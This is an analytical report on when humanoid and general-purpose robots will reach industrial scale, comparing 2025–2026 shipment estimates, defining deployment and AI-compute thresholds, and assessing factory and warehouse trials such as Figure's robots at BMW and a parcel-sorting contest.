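# When humanoid and general-purpose robots will reach industrial scale and add to demand for AI compute

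## What is being forecast, and the quantities it depends on

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and is built to work in places designed for people. It is one kind of general-purpose robot, a robot of any shape that its owner can move between many different tasks without re-engineering it for each. Most factory robots today are mechanical arms that stay in one spot and do one job. Investors have put billions of dollars into replacing or supplementing them with robots that could change jobs. Forecasters want to know when these newer robots will do a meaningful amount of industrial work, and when training and running them will take a noticeable share of the world's AI computing capacity. More robots at work means more computing, but demand for computing doesn't closely track the number of robots, because a company can use a lot of computing to train a robot's model before it sells any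 robots.

### Arms, mobile manipulators and humanoids

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and had about 5 million in service, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association that compiles the industry's statistics. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita gives a more precise figure of 603,000 installations in *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*. China installed 354,000 of these robots. Electronics makers, carmakers, and metal and machinery firms accounted for over 70% of the Chinese total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

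In a draft of its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes of motion. (A manipulator is the arm without the gripper or tool at its end.) "Multipurpose" is a little misleading, because Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical handbook, explains it as the ability to adapt to a different application *with* physical alteration. A welding arm could in principle pack boxes, but someone would first have to change its tool, write a new program and build new fixtures to hold the parts in place. The cost of repeating that engineering for each new job is a large part of why an arm tends to keep the same one for years.

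A mobile manipulator is a robot arm on a mobile base. IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot, its category for machines that do useful tasks for people or equipment, so one machine appears in two sets of statistics.

Humanoids are harder to define. ISO's draft describes a robot with body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human, and a note to the entry includes travel by the lower limbs. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form on which suppliers report their numbers, accepts legs or wheels but requires a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and autonomous operation, which excludes teleoperation (control by a person at a distance). A wheeled robot that meets these requirements is therefore a humanoid in IFR's count but arguably only a mobile manipulator under ISO's wording.

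For a forecast of industrial work, a robot's shape matters less than its ability to change tasks. A humanoid that only carries bins between two conveyors is not general-purpose, but a pair of arms on wheels may be if it sorts, packs and loads machines. According to Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, the IFR judged in a position paper that single-purpose humanoids were much closer to deployment than general-purpose ones.

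The ability to change tasks matters because a fixed arm pays for itself only where there is enough identical work to cover the engineering, and much manual work comes in small, varied batches. A robot that could learn the next job from a few examples or an instruction would spread its cost over many such jobs, and its maker could sell the same model for all of them. IFR's *Humanoid Robots* says human-like dexterity and adaptability suit complex tasks that conventional programming can't handle. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that because billions of people do physical work, a robot able to do most of it at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand.

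Manufacturing has room for more robots. In November 2026, IFR put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has one for about every nine. But the argument for general-purpose robots holds only if they are both capable and cheap, and generality is worth little where an existing machine already does the task faster. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes that humanoids competing with traditional automation have to match it on cycle time (how long each repetition takes), energy use and maintenance cost.

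### From prototype to fleet

News about robots runs together five events that can lie years apart.

A prototype works when a robot completes a task under conditions its maker controls. This proves that the task is possible, but demonstration videos rarely show how often the robot fails or how fast it works over a full shift.

In a pilot, a customer tests a few robots on the task at its own site, and the pilot can end without an order. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

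A robot counts as shipped when it leaves the manufacturer, but it may not be in use yet. Müller notes that even an ordinary industrial arm shipped during the year may, at the end of it, still be in transit, in a warehouse, or with an integrator (a firm that fits robots into a customer's production line). The gap between shipment and use is much larger for humanoids, because many buyers never intended to put them on a production line. Estimates for 2025 range from about 7,000 humanoids sold to about 16,000 produced, depending on what is counted. Bieller says that much of the buying was for purposes such as research, data collection or marketing, as do Denain and Rivière.

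Productive deployment begins when a robot does paid, repeated work for the sake of its output. This is the event that matters for forecasting industrial work, but it is poorly measured. IFR asks humanoid suppliers for the start of productive operation at the customer's site, but accepts shipments from suppliers that cannot provide it. A published "installation" may therefore be a robot that has only been shipped. Teleoperation makes productive deployment even harder to measure, because a remote operator may produce useful output through the robot without saving the employer any labour.

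Finally, a fleet (the robots in service at a given time) matters to the economy when its combined output is large enough to affect production, prices or employment in a whole sector. That output depends on how fast the robots work and for how many hours, as well as on how many there are. If robots have a relative throughput of one half, meaning that each produces half as much per hour as a person on the same task, then 100,000 of them replace 50,000 workers during the hours they run. They may make up some of the difference by running at night.

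### Units of computing

The neural network models that control these robots need computing power for both training and inference. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, which repeatedly turns camera images into movements while the robot is working. Computation for both is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

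Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform at most about 10^15 such operations a second at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the same capacity from any chip or mix of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* measures in H100e the computing power that the leading AI developers use for research, training and inference.

Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips enter use three months after sale. These estimates cover data-centre hardware and exclude the small processors inside robots.

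The total is also growing very fast. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI projection that the number of AI chips will double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The growth rate depends on the measure. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations, which is a doubling in about nine months. Over the same year, Epoch AI's index of capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That index models a workload in which each request carries a context of 262,000 tokens (fragments of text), so it depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Robot control mostly involves shorter inputs and stricter deadlines, and neither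 measure fits it exactly. Peak operations are the more convenient measure because H100-equivalents are also based on them.

### Four thresholds

To make forecasts comparable, this report defines "meaningful" and "material" numerically. Deployment is meaningful when the number of humanoid and other general-purpose robots entering productive use each year is a tenth of the number of industrial robots that factories install, and large when the two numbers are equal. The compute load is material at 1% of the world's AI compute and large at 10%.

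| Threshold | Definition | Size on the latest base |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful deployment | 10% of yearly industrial-robot installations | about 60,000 productive robots a year |
| Large deployment | 100% of yearly industrial-robot installations | about 600,000 productive robots a year |
| Material compute load | 1% of world AI compute | about 160,000 H100e |
| Large compute load | 10% of world AI compute | about 1.6 million H100e |

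The deployment thresholds are fixed at levels based on 2025 installations. IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would raise the lower threshold only to about 81,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. The compute thresholds have to change with the stock of AI chips. If the projection of 200 million chips is right, and those chips are counted in H100-equivalents, 1% of the stock at the end of 2028 will be 2 million H100e, more than a "large" load at the end of 2025. A robot fleet's share of AI compute will rise only if the fleet grows faster than AI data centres or each robot comes to need more computing.

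These fractions were chosen for clarity, and a forecaster could defend others. Sixty thousand robots a year is more than the roughly 38,500 that the United States, the second-largest market, installed in 2025, so even the lower threshold is high by the robot industry's standards. But even the *large* threshold is tiny relative to the workforce. It would add one robot a year for every 500 of the roughly 300 million manufacturing employees worldwide that IFR's density figure implies. A forecaster interested in wages would want a threshold in hours of labour replaced. Counting machines also treats a slow humanoid and a fast welding arm as equals, but it allows comparison with a data series that is long, public and fairly consistent.

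### The chain of quantities

Three relations connect robots shipped to computing power used:

- fleet = past shipments − retirements
- running load = fleet × productive share × share of hours active × compute per active robot
- total load = running load + training and simulation

Retirements are rarely observed, so statisticians assume a service life. For most countries, IFR assumes that every industrial robot works for 12 years and then stops, so the stock of working robots equals the number installed over the last 12 years. The regional figures in IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) allow a rough check. Installations in the three regions shown add up to about 4.45 million from 2014 to 2024. The reported stock is 4.66 million, which leaves about 210,000 for robots installed in 2013 and robots outside those regions.

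A 12-year service life is a doubtful assumption for humanoids. Müller cites a study from 2000 suggesting that conventional robots may last closer to 15 years, but expects low-cost robots to last less than five. At steady shipments of 600,000 a year, a 12-year life gives a fleet of 7.2 million and a four-year life gives 2.4 million. The assumption hardly matters during rapid growth, because if shipments double every year, robots from the last four years make up about 94% of all those ever shipped. Service life becomes important when growth slows and replacements take up much of the factories' output.

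The productive share excludes robots bought for research, display or data collection. (Robots collecting data do use computing power, but it is counted under training.) The share of hours active is a share of all hours in the week, so a robot working two eight-hour shifts five days a week is active 48% of the time. Compute per active robot is the least certain term. It depends on the model and on where the model runs, because computation on a chip inside the robot adds no running load to data centres.

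Data-centre chips are never all busy, so a load requires more installed chips than it would if they ran continuously. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adjusts for this in its estimate for China's AI services. It converts 237,000 H100e running continuously to about 431,000 installed, assuming that inference chips are in use 55% of the time (plausible range 40% to 70%). A robot load needs the same adjustment because the thresholds above are shares of operating chips, not of calculations performed.

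Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1 million robots, of which 60% are productive, and that each productive robot is active half the time and uses 0.1 H100e of data-centre compute while active. The average load is 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 30,000 H100e. At 55% utilisation, that takes about 55,000 chips, or 0.3% of those operating at the end of 2025. Because the terms are multiplied, errors in them multiply too, so a forecast that is three times too high on both fleet size and compute per robot overstates the load ninefold. The average can also understate the number of chips needed, because if most robots work the same daytime hours in the same region, the data centres serving them must cover the peak load.

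Training and simulation (practice runs in a physics program instead of on real machines) are added separately because they do not scale with the fleet in the same way. One trained model can control ten robots or a million. Dividing the year's total training FLOP by what a single chip can deliver in a year puts training in the same unit. For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 800 H100s for a year if each sustained 40% of its peak speed. Finishing the run in a month would take about 12 times as many chips for a twelfth of the time.

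## How many humanoid robots have been sold and what they are used for

At least seven organisations have estimated how many humanoid robots the industry made or sold in 2025, and the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. Much of the spread arises because the organisations define "humanoid" differently. None of the totals measures how many robots were put to productive work, which was probably 2,000 or 3,000 at most.

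### Rival counts for 2025

The lowest figure, about 7,000 sales, comes from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). It covers only full-size robots, taller than 140 cm, that are intended for commercial or professional work other than research and entertainment. It also excludes consumer and military models, according to Reuters. IFR bases its service-robot figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true number under its definition could be higher.

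The other counts are broader. The consultancy Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids, according to China Daily. Denain and Rivière put production at about 16,000, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same number for installations. Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026) reports that the market-research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) counted nearly 18,000 shipments. The bank UBS estimated 18,600, according to Deep News' *UBS Predicts Humanoid Robot Demand to Reach 30,000 Units by 2026*. The research firm Interact Analysis put production at over 20,000.

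| Count | 2025 total | What it counts | Small models | Wheeled models | Research and entertainment robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | sales | out (over 140 cm only) | in | out, by intended use |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | shipments | in | in | in |
| Denain and Rivière | about 16,000 | production | probably in | unclear | in |
| Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | installations | in | in | in |
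| IDC | nearly 18,000 | shipments | in | in | in |
| UBS | about 18,600 | shipments | in | in | in |
| Interact Analysis | over 20,000 | production | in | in | in |

Some entries for small and wheeled models are inferred from the figures for one company, AgiBot of Shanghai. IDC credited it with about 5,200 robots in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). Omdia, Counterpoint, UBS and Interact Analysis all give AgiBot about 5,000 or more, so they very likely count its smaller and wheeled machines too.

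AgiBot's other 3,900 robots also help explain why IFR's total is so low. Unitree shipped about 5,000 robots, and its main model, the G1, is small too. Booster and Noetix, which mostly make small robots, shipped about 1,000 each, according to IDC. Tarre lists them under translations of their Chinese names, Accelerated Evolution and Songyan Dynamics. Subtracting all these robots from IDC's 18,000 leaves about 7,100, almost exactly IFR's number.

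The match is partly luck, because the height rule removes fewer than 10,900 robots. Some of AgiBot's 3,900 were wheeled machines that may be tall enough for IFR to count, and Unitree sells some full-size models. IFR also excludes research and entertainment models, and its sample is missing some suppliers, which could account for the rest of the gap between IFR and IDC. Differences in definition still plausibly explain most of that gap.

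They explain much less of the disagreement among the broader counts. IDC's total is 5,000 higher than Omdia's, mostly because it leaves nearly 8,000 robots for makers other than AgiBot and Unitree, while Omdia's leaves about 3,600. For example, IDC gives Leju Robotics, a Shenzhen company, about 1,000 robots, and Omdia gives it between 150 and 500. Omdia's first figure for Unitree, 4,200, was also low. Omdia later put Unitree above 5,000, according to DW, and Unitree claims more than 5,500.

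Counts of humanoid robots can depend as much on whether the robots were produced, installed or sold as on their shape. Counterpoint gives Tesla nearly 5% of installations, or almost 800 robots, while Omdia estimates 150 to 500 and IDC described Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. A robot that stays in its maker's own buildings has been produced and perhaps installed, but not sold. Timing adds a smaller discrepancy, because in a fast-growing industry some of the robots built in December reach customers in January. On a broad definition, a fair estimate for 2025 is roughly 16,000 to 20,000 humanoids.

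### Shipments in 2026

More humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, by every broad count available. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports more than 22,000 for the half-year. IDC counted close to 25,000, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Smart Analytics Global, a smaller firm, counted about 19,100, according to *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026).

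| Count, first half of 2026 | Total shipments | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,500 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |

Counterpoint and IDC both count shipments, and both include small robots, wheeled robots, and robots for research and entertainment, so their definitions can't explain much of the difference between their totals. IDC's total is higher, even though its figures for the two leading companies are lower, because it counts twice as many robots from all other companies. Errors are most likely in that part of the count, because China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, many of them small.

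The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry body, claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots in the half-year (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). That is at least a quarter more than IDC's figures imply for Chinese makers. The claim could be right if the research firms are missing small manufacturers, but the alliance represents an industry that benefits from high figures, so IDC's count is safer to use.

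The ranking of the top two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, depends on how "humanoid" is defined. Unitree objects to counting wheeled robots as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). AgiBot's G series runs on wheels, so counting only two-legged robots might put Unitree first.

IDC's 432% growth rate compares the first half of 2026 with a very weak first half of 2025. Its figures imply only about 4,700 shipments in that earlier period and nearly 14,000 in the second half of 2025. Shipments therefore grew about 80% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, a doubling time of seven months. That is still very fast, and close to the six-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière found for production from 2022 to 2025.

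Counterpoint's figures, published in December, show that humanoid robot shipments kept growing in the third quarter. Shipments passed 16,000 in the quarter and 38,000 for the first nine months, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The quarter's shipments were over 40% above the average for the previous two quarters. AgiBot had 28.8% of shipments, Unitree 26.1%, UBTECH 19.8%, Booster 5.3% and Galbot 5%.

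Those shares imply that AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its average quarter in the first half. UBTECH, a listed company in Shenzhen, shipped about 3,200 in the third quarter, up from about 1,000 in the entire first half. A new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions contributed to the increase, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), so the increase is weak evidence of demand from factories.

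These estimates put AgiBot's shipments for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 at about 19,500 in total. That is close to the company's own figure, a cumulative production of 20,000 as of September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. The research firms may depend on AgiBot for their numbers, so the match shows that the figures are consistent more than it independently confirms them.

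### China's share

China's share of the humanoid robot market can mean robots made there or robots used there, and reports often mix the two. Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to IDC figures in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese companies' share at over 97%. In 2025, China accounted for more than 90% of production, according to Interact Analysis figures in Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*, and more than 80% of installations, according to Counterpoint.

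A Chinese share above 90% fits the company-level data better than lower estimates do. Global Times, for example, cites a Xinhua figure of 14,400 robots from Chinese producers in 2025, about 80% of the world total. That would leave about 3,600 for companies elsewhere, which is hard to believe. IDC put shipments by the American companies Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in the tens, and even Omdia's higher estimates for Figure, Agility and Tesla are no more than 500 each.

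### Who buys them, and why

Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments in the first half of 2026, as El Diario Web reports it, is the most detailed:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

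IDC uses different categories but reports a similar pattern, with about 70% of the robots going to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, and about 30% to real-world work. Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, appears to contradict this. She said that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, but she probably counts paid entertainment as commercial. In Counterpoint's breakdown, all the categories except data production and research add up to 70.3%, which is consistent with her figure. Renting out a robot to dance at a shopping centre can earn money, but it is weak evidence that humanoids can do industrial work.

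Entertainment is a natural early market for humanoid robots because customers are paying for novelty and mistakes do little harm. AgiBot's small X2 is common in China's rental market for performances, according to Counterpoint Research. Customers can rent one for an event without working out whether buying it would pay off over several years.

Corporate and academic labs buy humanoids to test their software on, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Unitree's G1 is especially popular with them. Most of Unitree's customers buy in small batches, for research or entertainment.

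The data-collection centres that IDC mentions are places where staff put robots through tasks to record examples for training. Some reports call them "data centers", but they are unrelated to the data centres that house AI chips. Leju's Kuavo robots work in several of them, according to Counterpoint Research. The Chinese state is an important customer here, but no published count separates its purchases from those of private companies. Counterpoint's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 22% of the industry's 2025 sales revenue to data production as a whole.

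Chinese state-owned companies also buy humanoids for other purposes. Fortune, citing Morgan Stanley, reports that China's 2025 orders totalled more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) and that state-owned companies placed many of them, for use in power plants, computing data centres and entertainment. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue that year at about $440 million. Orders are not the same as revenue, but a market of this size is clearly sensitive to purchases by Chinese state bodies.

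Some of the state's demand is for real work. In April 2026 State Grid, the Chinese electricity network operator, planned to buy 500 humanoids for work on live power lines at about 5 million yuan ($734,000) each, according to Zhang, in *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*. These robots are specialised equipment for dangerous jobs, and at that price they are far from cheap substitutes for ordinary labour.

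Factories and warehouses took about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing alone accounted for 17% of revenue in 2025, but probably a smaller share of robots sold, because factory models are likely to cost more than small entertainment ones. Many industrial buyers are still running trials, and Interact Analysis found that government subsidies, strategic investments or supply-chain partnerships often supported such projects. A carmaker that has invested in a robot company, or hopes to sell it parts, has reasons to run a pilot even if the robot loses money.

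This mix of buyers makes shipments a poor guide to industrial demand. Labs and data centres buy robots in the hope that robots will become useful, and could stop once they have enough or run out of money. Phyllis Wang, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Zhang that a better indicator is whether industrial customers who received early robots order more. A repeat order shows that the customer tried the robots and still wanted more, though subsidies could distort this indicator too.

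### How many are doing productive work

Interact Analysis estimated that only around 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications. With production at 20,000, that is about 2,000 robots, up from dozens in 2024, and about a thirtieth of the 60,000 productive robots a year that would count as meaningful deployment. IDC put the real-world share at 16% of about 18,500 shipments, or roughly 3,000 robots.

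Both numbers are probably too high as estimates of productive deployment, which excludes trials. Most of the operational projects that Interact Analysis found were small proofs of concept, and the carmakers' pilots that Bieller of IFR described had at most double-digit numbers of robots per plant. Even at 50 robots per plant, it would take 40 plants to use 2,000.

IFR's count of 7,000 "commercial and professional" humanoids could be consistent with this, because IFR classifies a robot by its intended use. If a university buys a full-size humanoid designed for warehouses and uses it to collect data, the sale fits IFR's category, but Interact Analysis would not count it as a real-world deployment. Such sales were probably common, since Bieller says that many buyers wanted robots for research or data collection. The two figures are compatible if fewer than 30% of the robots in IFR's count were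 doing the kind of work they were designed for.

The number has risen a lot since then. Thirty percent of IDC's 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work. If the share was the same in the third quarter, about 4,800 of Counterpoint's 16,000 shipments did too. Adding those from 2025 gives about 15,000 humanoids in real-world work by the end of September, assuming few have gone out of use.

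Any estimate of how many of the 15,000 humanoids are past the trial stage depends on judgement. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said that deployments in manufacturing and warehousing were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. Service robots have gone further, according to IT之家. Galbot's robots have moved from pilots to daily operation in pharmacies that it runs with the delivery company Meituan, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. If between a quarter and a half of the 15,000 do paid, repeated work, that is roughly 4,000 to 8,000 humanoids today, most of them probably in shops, parks and reception areas.

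On the same assumptions, about 4,000 to 8,000 humanoids a year are entering productive use, or 7% to 14% of the threshold. Even if every robot sent into real-world work in 2026 proved productive, the total would be about 16,000 a year, just over a quarter of the threshold. The threshold also includes general-purpose robots that aren't humanoid, but these counts don't, so the true shortfall is somewhat smaller.

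## How well robots perform factory and warehouse work

Humanoid robots can now do a few simple handling jobs for hours at a time. They have nearly matched a person's speed at placing parcels on a conveyor, but some of the best-known factory models still work at half human speed or less. Reliability is a bigger obstacle than speed, and so is transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks that a robot's developers did not specifically train it on. Most humanoids fail too often to work unattended, and few have shown transfer.

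### Epoch AI's assessment

The two researchers behind Epoch AI's study of robot production also assessed what robots can do. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. For each task they looked at the best robot of any shape, leaving out machines that follow a script or a remote operator. They placed each task at one of five stages:

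- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

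Their five industrial tasks ranged from the lowest stage to the highest.

| Industrial task | Stage, February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug connectors into exposed ports, but none has worked inside a case |
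| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots succeed at three to five times the human time, on objects they trained with |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid works for an hour with 95% accuracy at a quarter of human speed |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Amazon and Boston Dynamics robots work in warehouses |

The ratings are low partly because the tasks are defined strictly. The furniture has to be a model the robot never trained on, and the keys have to be new to it too. Factories often need much less, so a robot can do one fixed version of a task commercially despite a low rating for the general task. For example, the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots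 to handle because they twist and sag. Rivière and Denain still rated cable connection as severely limited, because nobody had shown a robot doing it in a cramped space with poor visibility.

Dexterity has also improved faster than some specialists expected. The designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, assumed that a robot would need to sense force to turn a key. The robotics company Physical Intelligence got its robots to do it using only cameras, and he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. But the robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts across the challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, and the company did not show them opening other locks.

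Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck is transferring skills to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations involve a robot trained for one task in one setting, and conventional automation built for that task will usually do it better. They also found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but considered this less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

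That argument is only partly convincing for factories. A robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work in a 20-hour day, but one at a tenth of human speed does only two. On an assembly line, long hours don't help, because the robot has to finish each cycle before the next part arrives. Slowness matters less in work that can wait, such as unloading a container overnight.

### Speed and output in trials

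Robot makers or their customers ran nearly all the trials with published results. A company running its own trial chooses the task, decides when to start and can choose not to publish a bad run. A long trial is still good evidence that the hardware can last and that the reported output is possible, but it is weaker evidence of what another customer would get, especially if the company leaves out how often people had to help the robots.

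**Figure 02 at BMW.** One of the longest trials took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, Figure AI's second humanoid, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the deployment lasted 11 months, and the robot ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Torka's press release for BMW, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives the length as ten months. The running time equals about 125 ten-hour shifts, or six months of weekdays, so much of the 11 months probably went to testing.

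Figure's robot had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its correct position. It had to complete each three-part cycle on BMW's line in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift, but did not report results against these targets.

The totals imply about 72 parts, or 24 cycles, an hour, while an 84-second cycle would allow 43 cycles. The robot may have been slow, stopped often, or waited for the line, but the published totals don't show which. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers almost never publish human cycle times for the same job, so the BMW figures are evidence of endurance but not of throughput relative to human workers.

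BMW also adapted the site by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robot's hardware failed most often in the forearm, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, Figure 03.

Figure 03 now does a different job at Spartanburg, picking mixed parts out of containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order that assembly workers need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the work but gives no speeds or success rates. Reporters BMW invited to watch in June saw slow, stiff movements, according to Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*. Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice-president in charge of the plant's logistics, told them the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly.

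**Figure 03 sorting parcels.** Figure's fastest result is on a much simpler task. In May 2026, it livestreamed three Figure 03 robots taking turns at a conveyor, finding each parcel's barcode and placing the parcel barcode-down. According to Noqta (2026), they handled about 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

During the stream, Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. He sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots sorted 12,732, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. The robots therefore sorted 98.5% as many parcels as he did. They averaged 2.83 seconds per parcel and Aime averaged 2.79, but his average includes meal and rest breaks. If his breaks added up to an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per parcel while working, and the robots ran at 89% of his pace. An employer pays for the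 whole shift, though, so the ten-hour totals also matter. Aime finished with blisters and a painful forearm, as ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports. An experienced sorter might have been faster or better able to keep up the pace.

The result made Epoch AI's speed estimate out of date within three months. In February, Rivière and Denain had put Figure's parcel-sorting humanoid at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. The two jobs may not have been identical, since the earlier robot also spread out plastic packages to make their barcodes readable, but that extra step can't explain all of a roughly fourfold improvement. Their "validated in lab" rating is harder to overturn, because they based it on the lack of real-world deployment, which a manufacturer's livestream does not demonstrate.

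In Figure's parcel-sorting contest, one person competed against several robots working in turn. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that one robot replaced another after about an hour and that the next change came over three hours later. With three robots sharing one position around the clock, each works an average of eight hours a day and does about as much as a person on an eight-hour shift, although it also works weekends. Two robots might have been enough if they charge quickly, but Figure's stream does not support the assumption that a single humanoid can work 20 hours a day.

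The livestream is better evidence than an edited video because viewers could see mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the robots placed some parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the conveyor. A critic quoted there noted that a real logistics centre must handle many exceptions that this task leaves out. TechRepublic cautions in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* that the results come from Figure's own stream. The parcel count is a useful measure of pace, but without an error count it doesn't show how many parcels the robots sorted correctly.

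Leju's Kuavo humanoids load parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, so their throughput is about 0.4 times the worker's. Their success rate is above 98%, and they have handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours over a year. These figures appear to come from the companies.

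Those totals are small for 15 robots working at 15 stations. If the 1,000 hours are their combined running time, each robot ran for an average of about 67 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only four parts an hour. Some robots may have arrived late in the year, but in either case the group produced far less than 15 robots working regular shifts at the stated pace would have. The cycle time and success rate may be accurate for the periods when the robots were working, but they don't show that the factory relies on the robots.

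UBTECH told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The robot moves parts between stations, stacks boxes and inspects products. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% by 2027. The current figure is more credible because it is unflattering to the manufacturer, and it fits the Leju result, but it is an overall estimate with no published trial behind it.

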